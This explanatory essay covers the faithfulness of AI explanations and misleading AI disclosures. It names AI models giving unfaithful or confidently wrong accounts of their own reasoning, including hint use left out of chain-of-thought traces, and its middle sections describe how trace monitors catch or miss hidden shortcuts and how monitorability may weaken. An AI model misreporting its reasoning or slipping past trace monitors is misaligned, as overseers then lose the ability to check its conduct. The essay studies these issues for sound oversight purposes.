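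A more basic objection is that the test counts omissions as unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that incompleteness explains part of the apparent unfaithfulness. If a loan applicant's postcode affected the decision, a trace that adds up the applicant's points without mentioning the postcode is incomplete, whereas a trace that says the postcode played no part is false. The distinction matters to a researcher deciding whether to discard a trace or look for what it omits. It matters less to an applicant who was refused because of the postcode, since either trace would mislead them.

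The test also works only on models that follow hints. Newer Claude models still do, though less often when the hint is wrong, and hints changed the answer in about 29% of Young's hinted runs. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect models to stop following hints as they improve, which would leave researchers with nothing to measure. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness.

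### The prediction test

Mayne and colleagues argue that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at predicting the model's answers in similar cases. They propose this as a different test of faithfulness, one that does not depend on tricking the model. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank's system penalises short credit histories should be better at guessing how it would treat a longer one.

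It is easy to get this test wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, in which the observer predicts the output for the same input that the explanation is about, from *counterfactual simulation*, in which the observer predicts the output for a changed input. In the forward version, an explanation could score well simply by giving the answer away. Mayne and colleagues therefore use the counterfactual version:

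1. A model receives a question, for example whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. It gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, which differs from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses what the first model will answer in the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
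4. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

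The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The topics included diabetes, income and a self-driving car's choices in an unavoidable accident. Five predictors made the guesses. Explanations improved prediction for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to scores of 11% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

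No model could have scored 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%. Qwen3-32B itself scored 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

Scores differed widely between subjects, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the car dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

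Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and roughly 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In the income data, the misleading cases were associated with changes in education and occupation, not with changes in sex or race. The models seem to have struggled to describe how they weighed the most relevant facts, and there was little sign that they were hiding social bias.

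#### Does the model know something that others do not?

A good score might only mean that any sensible explanation helps. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
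| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations worked better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. But the table also shows that an outside model given only the question and the answer could produce explanations that were nearly as useful, so most of the score reflects what any competent explainer could have guessed. About two to four percentage points seem to come from self-knowledge.

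An explanation can also help people predict a system's decisions without being faithful. Suppose the bank's system relies on postcodes, and people in the penalised postcodes usually have short credit histories. A rationale that cites short credit histories would predict many of the system's decisions correctly. It would fail only on applicants whose postcode and credit history would lead to different decisions, and a real dataset may contain few of them. Mayne and colleagues chose real cases because artificial changes can produce absurd ones, such as medically inconsistent patients. But a researcher who suspects a particular hidden factor will have to construct cases that isolate it.

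#### Results that disagree

The evidence from other prediction tests is mixed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, though the study covered a single domain.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for explanations of behaviour in more natural transcripts. The researchers tried five predictors, from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, and explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions. They then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong statements about what would change the model's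 behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain why their result differs from Mayne and colleagues', which seems likely. A patient record lists a handful of features and the model answers yes or no, so an explanation that names the two or three most important features is useful. In an open-ended conversation, almost anything could have influenced the response. Most people use chatbots this way, so the more encouraging result may not apply to their use. It applies better to a bank that uses a language model to make yes-or-no decisions from a form.

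### Tasks too hard to do without a trace

METR accepts that people cannot take everything in a trace at face value, but argues that traces are still useful. Its researchers compare a trace to a scratchpad. A model can pick up the hint that a professor favours answer B without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear in the trace. If the model needs several steps to make sense of a clue, however, it will do better by writing them out, where a reader can see them.

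To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, which made a lucky guess very unlikely. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. To find out which clues required written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to decipher them immediately, without a reasoning trace. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B.

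The results depended on how strictly METR defined faithfulness. The strict definition requires a trace to acknowledge that the model used a clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to contain every major step of the reasoning. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a trace might attribute the numbers to a dream, then multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 to get 23. This trace is unfaithful under the strict definition, since there was no dream, but a reader can follow how the model got its answer.

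The models were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even on complex clues, but they almost always were by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three whose trace plausibly failed to show either the steps or the use of a clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem honestly.

METR also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without telling it whether there had been a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the traces in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. Detection remained at about 99% for the simplest clues, where the traces were often unfaithful. An unfaithful trace can therefore still reveal what the model was doing, for instance because it lacks the work an honest solution would need.

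Some features of the experiment favoured detection. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR told them to use them, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The problems solved with clues were also harder than those solved without, a difference that a monitor could not rely on in real use. METR describes clue use as a strained stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

METR's reply also excludes simple influences. METR notes that a model reviewing a CV may take a protected characteristic into account without any sign of this in the trace. The same would apply to a bank's system that marks down applicants from certain postcodes. The reply is therefore more reassuring about long and complicated misconduct, such as planning sabotage, than about the kind of bias that worries a loan applicant.

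More recent findings suggest that this reassurance may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. METR's results come from 2025 models, and later models may not need a trace for tasks that those models could not do without one.

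### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where the explanation and the model diverge. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or even for a particular kind of input. They don't specify how to set that standard, which should depend on what the reader wants to do.

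An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know whether to contest the decision and what to change before applying again. The model's rationale can skip steps of the calculation and still be faithful enough, provided that changing the factor it names would change the decision and that it omits nothing that would give the applicant grounds to object. The bank can check both conditions by running altered applications, including some that change factors the rationale does not mention. A good average score for the system is of little use to applicants, who cannot run these tests or tell whether their own rationale is one of the few that mislead.

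This standard has to apply to the text the user sees, which may not include the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares several AI vendors' documentation, OpenAI supplied summaries instead of raw traces in May 2026, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted traces by default.

An auditor looking for a particular problem across thousands of decisions can use traces that are incomplete in most respects, provided that they reliably reveal that problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that showing traces are faithful does not show that a monitor can catch misconduct by reading them, or the reverse. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the monitor misses the problem and how often it raises a false alarm.

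Even with METR's very good detection rates, most alarms could be false if forbidden shortcuts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 traces involve one. A monitor with those rates would catch 99 of them but also flag about 376 traces without a shortcut, so only about one alarm in five would be genuine. That may be acceptable if somebody can investigate 475 cases, but it would be unfair to penalise anyone because of an alarm alone. To test for a simple influence such as a postcode, the auditor would do better to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, because a trace that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the postcode had no effect.

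A developer fixing a fault can use much less reliable explanations. If the model's stated reason for an error is a misread date, the developer can correct the date and run the system again. Explanations that are right only half the time are still useful when each one takes a minute to test.

A developer who uses traces as a safeguard needs a far higher standard, because nobody retests each explanation before the system acts. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average and may not provide enough assurance where a single failure could be serious. The developer needs evidence about the rare cases in which traces mislead, and has to gather it again for each new model.

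## When does a disclosure mislead?

A developer whose system generates an unfaithful rationale may not have intended to mislead anyone. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition, and philosophers usually require intent. On the traditional definition that Mahon (2008) discusses in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On this definition, a bank that sincerely but wrongly tells an applicant that postcodes play no part in its decisions misleads the applicant without deceiving them. Some philosophers, however, accept that people can deceive by mistake.

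The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses a test that does not require intent. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. **A misleading claim, omission or practice.** It only has to be likely to mislead. The FTC does not need to find somebody who was actually misled.
2. **A reasonable consumer.** If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it.
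3. **Materiality.** The point must be likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But a seller does not have to guard against every misunderstanding. The FTC's policy statement quotes an earlier decision that allows sellers to advertise "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark.

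An omission misleads when people need the missing information to avoid drawing a false conclusion from a claim, a practice or their own reasonable expectations. For example, a developer misleads people if it advertises a medical chatbot as suitable for all patients without disclosing that it tested the chatbot only on adults. An omission is not deceptive just because the missing information would help consumers. A developer that publishes nothing about its training data may be secretive without being deceptive.

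Intent still has a minor role. If there is evidence that a seller meant to imply a claim, the FTC infers that the claim was material.

The FTC's approach has a practical advantage for judging AI disclosures. Recipients can rarely find out what a developer intended, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. They are more likely to find out whether a statement left them with a false belief. Disclosures can create false beliefs through false statements, selective truths, empty explanations and honest mistakes.

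### False statements

In 2023 the American media company Cox Media Group began selling small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox claimed that AI could identify likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. Cox acknowledged on its website that this was creepy, but said it was great for marketing.

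The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It offered businesses territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, but the lists covered the whole country. When customers doubted that the service was lawful, Cox replied that consumers had opted in, meaning that they had accepted the terms of service of their apps and devices.

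In May 2026 the FTC announced that Cox had agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms that worked with it $25,000 each, with the money going to Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to a Cox spokesperson, an outside vendor had supplied the promotional materials, and Cox had withdrawn them and discontinued the product. If Cox believed its vendor, a philosopher might say that it had not deceived anybody. Under the FTC's test, it doesn't matter who wrote the advertisement, because customers paid for a service that did not exist. The complaint also alleges that Cox coached its employees on how to answer sceptical customers.

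Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, but the FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would achieve 50% on a test in which half of the texts are AI-written. The company also said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing.

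The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well such tools work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, the FTC says. The evidence requirement matters because many accuracy figures are neither clearly true nor clearly false. A vendor that has never tested its system does not know whether "98 percent" is true, but buyers will reasonably assume that it ran a test.

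Both cases ended in settlements, so the FTC's accounts remain allegations. The cases also involved simple product claims, which the agency could compare with what customers received. In mid-2026, the FTC (2026) took a more contentious step and proposed applying the deception standard to what AI systems output. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims, because users reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy. The digital rights group EFF asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Any test for deception requires somebody to decide what is true, which is much harder for a chatbot's answer about politics than for the contents of an email list.

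### The best of ten

A developer can also mislead people with accurate numbers. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants of a model. Their scores will still differ by chance, for example because some variants happen to get easier questions. If these differences follow a bell curve, any one score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores scatter) above the average. The chance that all ten scores fall below that level is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Its expected lead over the average is 1.54 standard deviations.

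| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

If the developer publishes only the best score, it reports a real result, but readers will mistake it for a typical one. If somebody tested the winning variant again, its score would probably fall towards the average.

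*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. The paper found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

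The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release. It also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the votes gave no good reason to think one copy was better. But a leaderboard shows ranks, and a casual reader would have seen one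 copy several places above the other.

The main disagreement is about how much developers gain from testing multiple variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their contests, and a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

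By the arithmetic above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* similarly argues that the result of an earlier version of the simulation was "entirely driven" by the variance its makers had chosen. The operators also simulated identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck, whereas Singh and colleagues allowed for variants that differ in quality too. Their figure is therefore too high as an estimate of luck alone, and the part of the gain that comes from quality isn't misleading if the developer releases the better variant it picked.

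The operators add that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. If a model gained 15 points by luck in its first 2,000 votes, that advantage would fall by about half after another 2,000. But people pay most attention to a new model's score at launch, when the effect of luck is largest. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer could test ten variants without triggering the label and still get about three quarters of the boost from testing 27.

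Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the operators on a separate problem with Llama 4. Meta had entered a version of the Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters, and the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was so. They then added the version that people could download. The original entry's name included the word "Experimental", but few readers would have concluded from this that they could not download the same model. The score was real but belonged to a different version from the one people could download. This is the clearest selective truth in the episode, because it does not depend on any estimate of luck.

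Private testing also has legitimate uses. Votes from real users help a developer choose well between candidate models. The operators said their policy of publishing scores only for released models prevented developers from simply reporting their highest test score. Willison objected that a developer could still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the others unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants. Readers could then compare the winning score with the rest, and developers could still test as they do now.

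Selection may matter less on benchmarks with fixed questions, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Their scores move together, so the best stands out less. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected lead of the best of ten is half what it would be if the scores were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, across a range of plausible correlations. Outsiders cannot work out the exact correction because they do not see the losing variants.

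Yang and Chen also examined another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they checked 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 claims, the difference between the models was too small to support the claim, even assuming the developer had tested only one variant. Readers who assume a higher-ranked model is better will therefore often be wrong, even when no developer has hidden anything.

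### Explanations with no content

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement if it makes people think they have learned a reason when they have not. The vendor that told American cities it had collected its training data "with proprietary methods" gave such an explanation. Cox gave another on its website: "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." Even if the service had used AI, a buyer would not have learned from this how it worked.

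Psychologists call such reasons *placebic*, after the placebo. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment in which researchers asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", almost as many as with a real reason. When the researchers wanted to copy 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference.

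*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek et al., 2019) tested whether the effect extends to AI. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group received real explanations for the recommendations, another placebic ones and a third none. The placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Choosing a meal is also a minor decision, and the photocopier results suggest that people may pay closer attention when more is at stake. Someone who has been refused a loan, for example, has a good reason to notice that "our algorithm assessed your data" explains nothing.

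Length can also mislead. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of deception without making the model more accurate.

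False explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people judge whether news headlines were true, with AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict, so checking the logic offers some defence.

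Those explanations were about the news, not about how the AI system worked. A false account of the system itself could be even harder to resist, since people can't look up why a model refused their loan the way they can look up a headline. Explanation tools are not a dependable safeguard either, because researchers have shown that the tools can be made to present an unfair model as fair.

### Honest mistakes

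A disclosure can mislead even when the discloser believes it. Anthropic, for example, revised its weapons-risk rating after disclosing the eleven-month gap in its filters. The company apparently believed its earlier rating, but that rating misinformed anyone who relied on it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticizes misleading numbers but contains a mistake of its own. A summary box puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. More tests should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation. The one in the box is probably left over from an earlier version. Many people read only the summary of a paper, and they would see only the higher number.

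It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a mistake is honest, but a pattern of mistakes offers some evidence. If honest errors were as likely to make a developer look better as worse, the chance that ten errors would all make it look better would be about one in a thousand. Even that pattern would not prove intent, because developers naturally recheck disappointing results more carefully than good ones and so miss more of the errors in their favor. A developer can reduce this bias by checking all its results in the same way.

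A correction helps recipients only if it reaches them. If a developer replaces a file on its website without telling anyone, people who read the old version will go on believing it. The Workado order addresses this problem by requiring the company to email customers.

### Ethics washing and open-washing

Critics also accuse companies of misleading the public about their values. *Ethics washing* means using the appearance of ethical conduct to avoid regulation or gain unearned trust. Mei and colleagues warn that deceptive appeals to transparency can serve this purpose, but they do not show how often this happens.

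If the FTC's account is right, Cox's assurance that consumers had opted in is a clear example, because it answered an ethical objection by citing consent that nobody had given. Other cases are more ambiguous. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the work, that the research team, which OpenAI had since disbanded, never received that much. People who believed that the team had those resources were wrong, and they may have worried less about the company as a result. But the promise may have been sincere when OpenAI made it, since a company's priorities can change in a year.

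The evidence for ethics washing consists mostly of individual cases, and the charge usually includes a claim about motive that outsiders cannot confirm. Outsiders can more easily establish whether a company did what it said it would do.

*Open-washing* means describing a model as open while withholding things that people expect an open model to include. The evidence of this is stronger because anyone can check what a developer has released. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including their data, documentation and licences. Many systems that their makers called open source offered little more than downloadable weights. The open releases that Mozilla examined in 2026 still lacked accounts of their training data.

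Developers can reply that "open" has no single meaning, and that downloadable weights are useful even without the data. That is a fair reason to release the weights, but a weaker reason to call the models open. The FTC's attention to the intended audience helps in judging the label. Most people who use a chatbot probably expect nothing in particular from the words "open source", but a programmer will reasonably expect to be able to use the software for any purpose. Meta called its Llama models open source, although their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. That restriction affects very few programmers, but others, such as the list of prohibited uses, apply to everyone.

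### A test for readers

A reader can judge any of these disclosures by asking two questions. What would a reasonable recipient come to believe, and is it true?

Suppose the bank announces that its system is right nine times out of ten. A reasonable applicant would conclude that the system is good at telling who will repay. But if 90% of applicants would repay, a system that approved everybody would also be right nine times out of ten. So the applicant's belief could be false even if the bank's number is accurate. To check, the applicant would need to know how often the system refuses people who would have repaid.

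Before looking for evidence, readers can write down what a disclosure led them to believe, because the belief is often broader than the statement. For example, a reader told "Our model came first" may conclude "this is the best model I can download". The reader can then look for the missing information, such as whether the tested version is the one on offer, how many other versions the developer tried, and what the developer tested them on. If the developer does not supply that information, the reader should treat the broader belief as unproven, but this does not mean the developer lied.

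Whether a disclosure misleads also depends on who reads it. An engineer who sees "90% accurate" may ask what score a system would get by approving everyone, while most loan applicants would not. The bank's announcement could therefore be harmless in a technical report but misleading in a letter to customers.

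## When does more information leave people worse informed?

The bank might try to avoid misleading its customers by sending them everything, including the full test results and a description of the training data. An engineer could use this, but most customers would stop reading, and some would miss the one figure they needed.

Extra information can leave readers worse informed because their attention is limited and they have to look at a statement before they can tell whether to ignore it. Suppose a bank sends a refused applicant five useful statements about its system, and the applicant is willing to read only five. If the bank mixes in 20 true but less useful statements, and the applicant still reads five, picked more or less at random, on average only one will be from the original five. If just one of the original statements would have shown that the refusal was a mistake, the chance of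 missing it rises from zero to 80%. Clear headings would help, because the applicant would no longer be picking at random.

Some disclosures are so long that hardly anyone will finish them. General Electric's 2014 annual report had 103,484 words on 257 pages, or about 400 words a page (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018, *Complex Disclosure*). Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has 186 pages. At the same density, it would contain roughly 75,000 words and take more than five hours to read at 240 words a minute. Technical prose usually takes longer, and the reader would still have to read the system card. The median model card on Hugging Face has 238 words, which would take about one minute at the same speed.

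### Pricing apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people, most of whom had help from a simple model, to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood.

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. One group had no model. The other four saw price predictions from a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose apartments whose predicted prices were almost identical under both models, so these four groups differed only in how the model was presented.

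Participants practised on 10 apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers had invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula did not account for how odd this combination was, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the formula should have been in the best position to notice this.

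They corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The two-fact formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it did not lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where most would have done better to accept its predictions.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
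|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible cause is *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could guess the model's inflated price quite accurately, and they could still see that guess when they gave their own estimate. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, but the effect remained, so this kind of anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

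However, the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which is not much to read. People may simply have trusted a model they understood until the warning gave them a reason not to. The first two experiments provide better evidence that the amount of information matters. In both, people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less weight.

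The participants were online workers, and the model was far simpler than a chatbot. An experienced estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms whether or not they saw the formula. The experiments are large enough to show that seeing a model's workings can make lay people worse at catching a mistake, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

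The idea that transparency can go too far is often based on a much smaller study, Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). It began with a university class in which some students had harsher graders than others. The students were content when the instructor promised to adjust their grades statistically, but were upset again when they saw both their original and adjusted grades.

Kizilcec tested this on 103 people taking an online course, whose classmates graded their essays. Software adjusted the grades for harsh or inaccurate graders. Each learner received the final grade alone, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or the grade and explanation along with the classmates' original grades and details of how the software had changed them. The learners then answered four questions, which gave a trust score from 0 to 6.

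| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation seems to have reassured disappointed learners, and adding the original grades seems to have cancelled the benefit. But the six groups in the table averaged only about 17 people each, so a repeat of the study could easily produce a different pattern. The longest message also contained a different kind of information, the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that these may have confused people, who reported understanding the process less well, or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result.

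Lower trust does not necessarily mean that people are worse informed. A learner who discovers that the software lowered a generous grade from a classmate may have a good reason to trust it less. A bank that chose whichever explanation produced the most trust could reassure applicants about an unfair system.

In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) objected that studies of how "too much information" confuses people were small and subjective, and proposed automatic measures of how clear and complete a description is. Newer experiments at least test the kind of text people now get from AI systems.

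### Long answers and reasoning traces

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's responses were correct. Errors were harder to catch in long responses than in medium-length ones, but short responses were no better than long ones. People had an estimated 54% chance of recognizing a wrong response if it was medium-length, 31% if it was long and 25% if it was short. They were also best at recognizing correct responses when these were medium-length, with an estimated 81% chance of doing so.

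When an AI gives an answer without an explanation or sources, people have little to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw only such answers got 67.2% of questions correct when the AI was right, but only 21.8% when it was wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

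Reasoning traces are harder to read than ordinary answers, partly because models generate them to reach an answer rather than to inform readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 25 people raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another 25 people summaries of under 100 words. The first group rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5, and the second at 4.55. Those who read the raw traces also reported much higher mental demand (4.65 against 2.87) and frustration. But participants only rated the text and did not have to find mistakes in it. A summary may be easier to follow because it omits the steps where the model went wrong.

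In a small preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in traces found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. But one participant who complained about the length also used repetition as a clue to where the errors were. Editing the traces would have made them more pleasant to read but might have removed that clue.

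Explanations can also lead people to make less use of what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made hiring decisions using AI advice with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more, but they made less use of knowledge that only they had. Similarly, a loan officer who has met an applicant could give too little weight to what they learned in the meeting after reading persuasive reasoning from the bank's AI system.

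### Complexity on purpose

Nobody profited from the overload in these experiments, but companies sometimes do profit from it. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* notes that managers sometimes add complexity to annual reports to give more precise detail, and sometimes to make the reports harder to understand. According to Jin and colleagues' 2018 paper, some accounting scandals, including Enron's, occurred even though the companies had disclosed what they were doing, because the information was buried in thousands of pages.

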